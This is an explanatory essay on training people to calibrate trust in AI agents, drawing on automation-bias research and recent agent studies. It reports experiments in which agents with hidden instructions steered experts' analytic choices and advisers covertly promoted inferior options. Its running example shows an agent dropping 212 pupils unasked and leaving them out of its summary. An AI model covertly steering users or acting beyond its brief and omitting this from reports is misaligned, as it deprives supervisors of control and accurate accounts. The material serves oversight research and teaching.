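# Critical delegation: training people to judge when to trust an AI agent and when to intervene

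## What it means to trust an AI agent the right amount

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that plans how to reach a goal it is given and carries out the plan with tools such as code, files and web access. Critical delegation means handing work to an agent and judging well how far to rely on it, what to check and when to stop it. Researchers studied how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators made similar judgements long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

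Suppose a researcher gives an agent a file of exam scores from 3,000 pupils and asks it to clean the data, test whether a tutoring scheme raised the scores, and write up the result. Within an hour, the agent returns a clean file, a script, a regression table and four paragraphs reporting a clear benefit. The script also drops 212 pupils as outliers, which nobody asked it to do. This may be routine cleaning, or the benefit may disappear when those pupils are put back in. The researcher can accept everything, redo everything by hand, or check a few parts and accept the rest, but has to choose without knowing which parts are sound.

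Asking a chatbot for advice on the same analysis would be different from delegating it to an agent. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish consultation, where a person collects suggestions and keeps control of the final decision, from delegation, where the person transfers decision authority to the system. A chatbot that lists six ways of handling outliers leaves the researcher to pick one, whereas the agent made that choice itself. Agents can make such choices on a large scale. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that conducts an entire literature review, from search to summary, in response to one high-level question.

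Delegation means handing an agent a task together with some of the decisions about how to do it. It is less clear whether responsibility goes with the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include the transfer of responsibility and accountability in their definition, which they wrote for networks where people and AI systems delegate to one another. Their definition fits badly when a researcher delegates work to an agent and puts their own name on the paper. Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that a model cannot take responsibility for a scientific claim because it cannot understand, justify or defend one. Here, "supervisor" means the person who delegates to an agent and remains responsible for the result.

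Mirończuk also separates routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, where the output becomes a basis for deciding which data, methods or interpretations should count. Dropping 212 pupils is cognitive delegation, even though it is part of "cleaning". Mirończuk expects researchers to be able to say which outputs they accepted, changed or rejected, and why, but not to be able to redo the work from scratch.

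### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief about how well the agent will do. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks, changes or rejects the agent's work. Lee and See (2004) define trust a little more narrowly in *Trust in automation*, a review that current studies still build on. They define it as an attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

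Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person can also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. The researcher with a midnight deadline may have doubts about the outliers and submit regardless. A colleague who thinks the agent is excellent may rerun every line because the journal requires it.

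*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces bad choices about automation to recognition errors (the person never notices that they could choose between the machine and doing the task by hand), appraisal errors (the person misjudges how useful either option would be) and action errors (the person judges both correctly and still picks the worse one). Teaching people how reliable an agent is can correct appraisal errors, but it will do much less for someone who never thought to open the agent's script, or who knew it needed checking and pressed "accept" anyway. This is one reason to be wary of using trust questionnaires to measure judgement. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, see evidence that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately.

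Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined four terms that the field still uses. *Use* is voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it.

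Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In the exam-score example, abuse might be a laboratory head sending every analysis through the agent and allowing ten minutes for sign-off, which training the researcher will not fix.

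### Calibration, resolution and specificity

What would the right amount of trust look like? Lee and See break the question into properties that a teacher can work on separately.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Suppose an agent gets 95% of file-cleaning jobs and 65% of statistical model choices right. A researcher who estimates 82% and 78% is about right on average and ranks the two tasks correctly, but sees a gap of four points instead of thirty. They will check the cleaning too much and the modelling too little.

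*Specificity* comes in two forms. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular parts of a system rather than the whole, as when a person judges an agent's code separately from its prose. It has high temporal specificity when it changes as the agent's capability changes, for instance when the file is ten times longer than last week's. A single overall opinion of an agent, such as "it's pretty good", has neither kind of specificity.

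### Why suspicion is not skill

Trust is a standing belief, but the researcher has to decide about particular pieces of work. Each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | The agent's work is good | The agent's work is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The supervisor rejects or changes it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

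The table applies to parts of a job as well as whole jobs. Within the same minute, the researcher might be right to accept the regression code but wrong to accept the missing pupils. Never giving the agent a task it would have done well is also under-reliance, though it leaves no record.

Advice to "be more critical" moves decisions from the top row to the bottom row, and can do so in both columns at once. Suppose an agent produces 100 pieces of work, 80 good and 20 bad, and a supervisor accepts 72 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones. After an alarming lecture on AI errors, the same supervisor accepts 56 good ones and 6 bad ones. Over-reliance has halved, from 12 to 6, but under-reliance has tripled, from 8 to 24, and total mistakes have risen from 20 to 30. Measured with signal detection theory, the statistics psychologists use for such yes-or-no judgements, the supervisor's ability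 to tell good work from bad is almost exactly the same before and after. Only the threshold has changed, meaning how sound a piece of work has to look before the supervisor accepts it. A supervisor who had learned something about bad work might still accept the 72 good pieces but only 4 bad ones.

An instructor who tested the supervisor only on flawed work would miss this and conclude that the lecture had worked, because the supervisor's catches rose from 8 out of 20 to 14.

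A higher threshold may still be the right policy. In the example, it stops six bad pieces of work but also rejects sixteen good ones, which is worthwhile if publishing a false result does more than about three times the harm of discarding a sound one. But anyone can raise their threshold in a minute, and rejecting everything catches every error while making the agent useless. Discrimination, the ability to tell an agent's good work from its bad work, takes longer to acquire. Being wary doesn't guarantee it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

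### What agents add to older automation

Unlike an autopilot, which has a fixed set of actions, an agent gets an instruction in loose everyday language and has to fill in the rest. The user therefore gives it what *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) calls "considerable discretion". This covers how the agent interprets the request, which actions it takes and how it reports them. The reporting matters for the researcher because the agent also wrote the four paragraphs of prose. If those paragraphs leave out the 212 pupils, reading them won't help the researcher find those pupils.

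Managers of people also hand over discretion, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains why their methods carry over imperfectly to agents. A manager can check a subordinate's understanding in conversation, and the subordinate has absorbed professional habits and unwritten rules over many years. A research assistant, for example, would probably know to ask before removing pupils from an evaluation. A supervisor cannot count on either safeguard with an agent, so the instructions have to include the reasons behind a task.

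Errors also build up across steps. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 language models on real documents from 52 professional fields. They paired every edit with its inverse, such as splitting a ledger by expense type and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original file, so any difference counted as damage. After 20 edits, even the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average.

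Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, and 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. If every pair of edits had lowered the score by the same proportion as the first, both would have finished near 40, so extrapolating from the first two edits would have underestimated both models, Kimi K2.5 by more.

These figures need careful interpretation because no person checked the files between edits and the main test gave the models no tools, although four models did slightly worse on average when the team added a basic set. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says the aim was to develop evaluation methods for long delegated tasks. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are out of date.

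The unevenness is probably the more lasting lesson. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models completed the twenty edits with essentially no loss, yet the best model overall reached the team's readiness standard of 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Scores also differed between versions, with GPT 5.4 finishing at 71.5 and GPT 5 at 48.3. A researcher who has learned to trust an agent's scripts has therefore learned little about its prose, and may have to relearn some of this after an update. People do not naturally judge each task separately. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about a system's accuracy on one task carried over to the next, where its accuracy was different.

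### A competency without a settled name

Several groups have described this skill under different names. The oldest work uses the term "appropriate reliance", which Raees and Papangelis define as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. This definition covers the table above very well, but the concept comes from experiments on advice, where there is no plan to approve and nothing to halt halfway.

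In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of tests and questionnaires for AI skills, Verí (2026) proposes a term that applies more directly to agents, "agentic operational competence". It means controlling authority, recovery, review and evidence while delegating to a system that uses tools. The behaviours include granting only the permissions a task needs, noticing when new evidence has overturned an approved plan, keeping a known-good version to go back to, and distinguishing an agent's claim to have finished from independent evidence that it did. Verí calls the label provisional and offers it as a hypothesis for people who build tests.

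In *Recalibrating Academic Expertise in the Age of Generative AI*, Lin and Sohail propose three "AI meta-skills" for researchers: strategic direction (deciding which tasks suit the AI and framing the request), critical discernment (finding the flaws in authoritative-looking output) and systematic calibration. The last term can confuse readers of Lee and See, because Lin and Sohail use it to mean adjusting and validating the AI's *output*, while the older literature treats calibration as a property of a person's trust.

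Other terms cover parts of the same idea. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses "justified delegation" for the question of how much authority the evidence about a system supports. Rousse and Scapini write of "orchestration expertise", with people in mind who must supervise work they could not do themselves. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) treats delegation as a decision about what to hand over, how to monitor it, and what chance there is of reversing it.

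"Critical delegation competency" is no better established than these terms, but it is a useful name for three abilities they cover unevenly: choosing what to delegate, noticing failure, and intervening in time.

Choosing what to delegate comes before the agent starts. The researcher could have let the agent remove duplicate rows and kept every decision about which pupils to exclude. Noticing means finding the line about outliers and recognising it as a problem, while leaving the sound parts of the script alone. This is hard even for experienced users. When Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 of them, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

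Intervening means pausing, narrowing, redirecting, undoing or stopping the agent's work, and its value depends heavily on timing. If the researcher stops the agent as it drops the pupils, the repair is one line of code. An hour later, the regression table and the four paragraphs also have to change, and after publication the public record has to be corrected too.

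## The evidence that people rely on automation too much and too little

A supervisor can stop an agent in time only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Experiments since the 1990s show that people look less carefully for problems when a machine seems to be checking for them. Other studies have found people ignoring machines that would have helped.

### Over-reliance before language models

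In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simple flight simulation in which they had to track a target and watch gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events on the gauges and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, but the experimenters had told the students that only the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Its users also followed about 65% of the recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

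Psychologists say that people make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on a machine's wrong recommendation. In the exam-score example, a researcher makes an omission error if they overlook the missing pupils because the agent's summary leaves them out. They make a commission error if they report a benefit because the summary includes one, although the regression table shows none.

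Professional pilots made these mistakes too. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes how pilots in a simulator received a false engine fire warning while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained much of it in terms of attention. Complacency, meaning too little checking of a system that usually works, appeared mainly when people had other tasks to do at the same time. This is a problem for anyone supervising an agent, because people usually delegate work so that they can do something else. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it.

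Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured over-reliance on automation in medicine in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. The experimenters had chosen its suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced.

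### An agent with a randomly assigned preference

The tasks in all these experiments had right answers, which the machine sometimes got wrong, but much of a researcher's work with an agent can't be checked against a known answer. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether experts actually make those decisions.

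In one study, 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysis was for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary, subsidised advice service. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not said how to measure productivity.

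Each analyst therefore had to make four choices to reach a recommendation (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) or compare their levels and adjust for other differences. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

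A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair. But each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's whole threshold, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The experimenters put these preferences in hidden instructions, along with the result of a fifth coin flip for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed account in the German trade press, adds that the instructions told the agent to be honest, to leave the data alone and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. The analysts did not know any of this, and none of them guessed it.

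Across the four analytical decisions, people chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been 50%, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report that people chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when their agent favoured it than when their agent favoured the alternative.

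Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But on 77% of decisions, KIberblick reports, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when their agent favoured it, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant. A 23-point rise in recommendations that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate was also not statistically significant.

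The agent still seems to have influenced the recommendation, mostly through the steps that led to it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four randomly assigned preferences to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or closing the service. They got 82% right, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have got 61% right.

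Afterwards, most people correctly remembered their decisions, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A reader of these reports would therefore have learned very little from a disclosure form that asked "how did you use AI?"

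### Deference without error

These analysts did not over-rely on the agent by the earlier definition, because either option was acceptable. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that most research on over-reliance can classify people's behaviour only when the right answer is known. Their trial instead measured deference, which is how often people settled an open question by choosing the option the agent favoured.

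There is a reasonable case that this kind of deference isn't a problem. It isn't foolish for someone with no strong view on how to weight farms to choose an option after hearing a sound argument for it. People often do the same with colleagues, and rejecting the agent's suggestion would not have improved the analysis. The trial also can't distinguish people whom the agent persuaded from people who simply went along.

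The board would have received a confident recommendation that depended heavily on choices that could have gone either way, signed by an expert who presented it as a professional judgement. The agent did not mislead anyone about the option it favoured, but it rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other one. An analyst who knew that the answer depended on the weighting could have run the analysis both ways and told the board. KIberblick makes the related point that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will miss such a choice, because it contains no mistake.

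Accepting an agent's defaults could also affect a whole field. Even agents that aren't randomly assigned a preference tend to make the same choices repeatedly. Without an assigned preference, the agent in the experiment chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If forty research teams use that agent and accept its defaults, their results will agree more than the evidence warrants, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

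There are several reasons to treat the 86% with caution. The experimenters told the agent to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent may argue less persistently. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of them had two years of experience or less. The experimenters registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. Still, the effect was 72 points, so even if these problems inflated it considerably, the true effect could be large.

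Following an AI can also lead people to worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker. The experimenters designed one option in each decision to be best. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. More than three-quarters of the people given this advice called it helpful. This is over-reliance in the usual sense, and it suggests that people's satisfaction is no better a guide to how well they judged than a justification they write afterwards.

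The farming trial also had a result in favour of using AI. Another 11 analysts had chosen to work without it. According to a second report on the same portal, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. That works out at six of 11 analyses and three of 50. The AI users were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes rather than 90.

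Nobody assigned those 11 people to work alone, so they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or motivation. The gap is too large to ignore, but we can't confidently attribute it to the agent. If the agent caused even part of it, then the agent made the analysts' work more competent while also settling most of their open questions. An instructor who tells trainees only that agents are dangerous would leave out this possible benefit.

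### A finished product with a hidden flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a task where the agent's usual answer is wrong. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company (data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers) work with the same agent while thinking aloud. The task, taken from a hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

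The instructions told participants that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in. The agent tended to go wrong at this step. For example, it might count anyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict leavers from their hours and meetings. The model would recover the agent's own rule and score above 90% accuracy, but that score would not show whether it could predict who really leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the thing to be predicted has leaked into the variables used to predict it. The experimenters got this flaw when they gave the agent the task and accepted its output without intervening.

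They sorted participants into eight experts and twelve novices by the participants' own account of their data-science experience. Everyone had 30 minutes.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

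The novices finished more, and the experts understood what they had made somewhat better. With so few people, the differences in completeness and validity could easily be chance. The last row is the most worrying. Of the 15 people who got as far as training a model, 11 had the leak and none of them noticed it, although four of them were experts. Only two participants recognised the problem or explicitly avoided it, and both were data scientists.

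Understanding depended on how people worked as well as on what they knew. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, looked at the data before asking for a model and challenged the agent's method. Novices more often pasted in the whole brief and let the agent decide. But three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them, who said "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," had handed everything to several agents working together and ran out of time before looking at the result.

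Across the group, people who made more of the decisions themselves understood more but completed less of the task. Two designers produced notebooks that scored 100% for completeness but could not explain anything about how their models worked. The expert with the best understanding completed an eighth of the task. The time limit probably explains some of this conflict, since the original hiring test gave applicants several days, and a researcher with a week could work more slowly and still finish.

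Simple checks were not enough. Two participants who completed the whole task had asked the agents for a review, but neither review led them to the leak. Two others read the agent's output closely but still scored only 38% for validity, and one said they couldn't identify problems. In a separate exercise without AI, 70% of participants caught a mistake that was visible in the wording of an analysis. None caught a passage that interpreted a negative correlation when the number printed beside it was practically zero, an error they could find only by comparing the text with the evidence.

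People who trusted the agent more at the start were more confident in their results and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no better. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as a source of hypotheses, which seems right for a study of 20 people from one company doing one task. Newer agents may avoid this particular leak, but supervisors would still struggle wherever an agent can produce work that looks finished but has a flaw that takes specialist knowledge to see.

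### Under-reliance

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the best-known evidence that people rely on automation too little. In its first experiment, participants used information from MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Most participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, but only about a quarter did after watching it make forecasts, including some bad ones. The model was more accurate than the participants, and many rejected it even after seeing it outperform them.

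Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) published *Algorithm Appreciation*, which seems to contradict the earlier work. Participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The exception was national security professionals, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

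The findings of the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues did not show people the algorithm's mistakes before asking them to use its advice. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who had not seen the model fail were happy to use it. Together the papers suggest that many people start out willing to rely on a machine but lose much of their trust in it when they see it make errors. With an agent, this could mean that a clumsy but harmless mistake, such as a badly labelled chart, reduces trust more than a serious mistake in the code that nobody notices.

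Disuse of alarms develops more slowly. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings that hospital software showed them as they prescribed drugs. Many of those overrides were correct because the warnings did not matter for the patient in question. But clinicians who get used to dismissing warnings may also dismiss important ones.

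Some of this follows from arithmetic, because when faults are rare, even a monitor that looks good raises mostly false alarms. If a monitor flags 95% of an agent's faulty steps and 5% of its sound ones, and one step in 200 is faulty, only about one flag in eleven will point to a real fault. A supervisor who stops reading the flags after a week has correctly learned that most of them are false.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had people do a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. Most people answered roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, which is a poor strategy. If a quarter of the alarms are real and people answer a quarter without being able to tell which are genuine, they miss three-quarters of the real emergencies and still waste time on false ones. They would do better to answer all of the alarms or none, depending on how harmful a missed emergency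 would be. It would be best to find further evidence that separates the real alarms from the false ones.

Radiologists can also rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was. The estimates did not make diagnoses more accurate on average, even though the AI alone outperformed most of the radiologists. Compared with an ideal statistical combination of the AI's estimate and their own reading, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's estimate and too much to their own reading.

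The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own. If the same faint shadow has misled both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement should not make the radiologist much more confident. A researcher has the same problem when an agent agrees with a hunch that the researcher mentioned in the instructions.

These results are compatible with the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed bad suggestions, because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists did when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared how much radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI with how much they should have, across all cases. A radiologist can give an AI's advice too little weight in general and still follow it when it is wrong, so being told to "trust it more" or "trust it less"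 doesn't help that person.

People sometimes misjudge their own ability rather than the machine's. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) studied people and an AI system classifying images. When the AI passed the images it was least certain about to people, their combined accuracy was higher than the AI's alone, even when the people were not very good at the task. But when people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained nothing.

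Participants delegated badly because they lacked what Fügener and colleagues call metaknowledge, the ability to tell which images they could classify themselves. Dislike of algorithms did not explain the problem, since participants appreciated the help and tried to follow a sensible rule of keeping the images they could classify and handing over the rest. Someone without metaknowledge could know exactly how reliable an agent is and still delegate badly, by keeping work the agent does better and handing over work they do better themselves.

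### Whether people and AI do better together

If people rely on AI both too much and too little, adding a person to an AI system could easily make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

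When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combinations also lost more performance on making decisions than on creating things such as text.

A capable person can make a more accurate AI's results worse by overriding it. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70% of the time, and the person overrides one answer in five without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Together they will be right 86% of the time. To improve on 90%, the person has to be right more often than the AI on the answers they override.

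This meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest because it covers classifiers and early language models, mostly giving advice on single decisions, and includes little evidence about agents that carry out an hour's work. More recent trials have found large gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's agents, which helps security analysts sort through emails that users have reported as fraudulent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

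That result is compatible with the older one. Bono compared analysts with and without an agent, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI usually do better than people without it. The lower rate of serious flaws among AI users in the farming trial fits this finding too. Whether the person improves on the agent is a separate and harder question, and it matters more as agents overtake people at more tasks. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that an extra human decision is most likely to do harm on those tasks.

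The newer studies also make it harder to judge the combination of person and AI by a single score. Ma and colleagues needed separate scores for finishing, validity and understanding, because people who did well on one often did badly on another. The farming analysts' choices had no correct answer to score. A supervisor who doesn't make an analysis more accurate may still be the only one who can tell a client which of its assumptions are open to dispute.

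### What moves people from one error to the other

Early experience with automation strongly affects how much people rely on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed this with a simulated cockpit in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Users caught about a third of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability had stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability had kept changing. People seem to stop checking automation after it has worked smoothly for a long time. In the mammography experiment, too, the radiologists had first seen ten cases in which every suggestion was correct. Dietvorst and colleagues found that early failures have the opposite effect.

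Once people have formed an impression of an AI system, they are slow to revise it. Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants use what appeared to be a single AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The experimenters had fixed the system's accuracy separately for each task. After each result, they compared the participant's updated belief about the system with the belief given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. For example, when they should have lowered an estimate from 90% to 70%, a typical participant would have stopped near 80%.

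This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, which looks like an overreaction to a few errors. The difference may be due to what the experiments measured. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly recorded a single choice between relying on the model and relying on oneself, and a slightly lower opinion of the model can reverse that choice if someone had rated the two about equally. How obvious the error is may also matter. The two experiments don't establish whether either explanation is right.

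People also carry their confidence in a system from one task to the next without good reason. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, every extra 10 points of confidence in the system at the end of one task raised the participant's starting estimate for the next by 3 to 4 points. Someone who finished grammar checking with a belief of 90% instead of 60% would have begun travel planning 9 to 12 points more optimistic, despite having learned nothing about the system's travel planning. Participants' decisions to accept the system's answer depended more on their beliefs about the system than on their confidence in themselves.

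Distrust can spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which a bad experience with one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A researcher whose first agent invented references may therefore refuse to use a different agent that would have cleaned a data file well.

Expertise can help or hurt people's judgment of automated advice. It somewhat protected radiologists against wrong suggestions, and both people who noticed the label leak were experts. But it also led Logg's security professionals to dismiss useful advice. In the farming trial, 凤凰网 reports, neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. In an older study of 50 professional mammogram readers, described in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers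 when they used a computer aid.

Specialist knowledge probably helps most when there is a specific flaw to recognise. It protects people less when every option is reasonable, and it may make the influence harder to notice. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents credited their own judgement, much as the farming analysts later left the AI out of their explanations.

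Workload mostly pushes people towards over-reliance. Checking an agent's work takes time and attention from their other tasks, and an agent can produce material faster than a person can read it. One novice in the study by Ma and colleagues said that a large amount of code arriving at once was hard to follow, let alone to correct. But when a machine mainly produces warnings, a busy person may ignore them, so workload can also lead to disuse.

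Higher stakes can make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People over-relied on it less when checking was easier or when a correct answer earned them more money. This suggests that people over-rely on AI partly because they decide checking isn't worth the effort, so making checks easier may help more than adding another warning.

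However, people are poor judges of how careful they will be. Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they usually were when working with AI, then compared their answers with what they did in a task. Seven of the twelve novices had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. The task may have been less familiar than their normal work, which would explain some of the gap. When asked the same question again after the task, only four of the 20 participants changed their answer, and three of those four rated themselves as more involved than before.

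## Deciding what to hand over before the agent starts

People tend to overestimate how closely they will supervise an agent, so it helps to decide what the agent may do before it starts. The supervisor can first split the job into tasks. For each task, they estimate how reliably the agent does it, how much harm an undetected error would do and whether anyone could undo it, and then ask whether they would recognise a bad result. Only then do they set permissions and checkpoints.

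Small jobs, such as renaming a column, don't need a plan. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor" for tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant, where specifying and verifying the work can take more effort than the task is worth.

### Splitting the job into tasks

The researcher with 3,000 exam scores made one request that contained several tasks. Suppose they also want the agent to email the findings to the schools that took part. The job then includes removing duplicate records, deciding which pupils to exclude, running the regression, writing up the result and sending it.

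Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Two are especially useful to a researcher: verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the outcome) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). Under their rule for splitting work, "contract-first decomposition", the delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test.

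Removing duplicates is easy to hand over, because the researcher can check the result by comparing row counts and pupil numbers before and after. No test can settle whether to exclude a pupil who scored zero, but the researcher can have the agent list the pupils with unusual scores and then decide which ones to exclude.

Tomašev and colleagues did not test this rule. Applied strictly, it would forbid a lot of useful delegation, including open-ended research, which they give as an example of a task that is hard to verify. The combined work can also be flawed even when each piece passes a check, as with the models with label leakage in the employee-turnover task. The rule is probably most useful for finding the decisions that no check covers.

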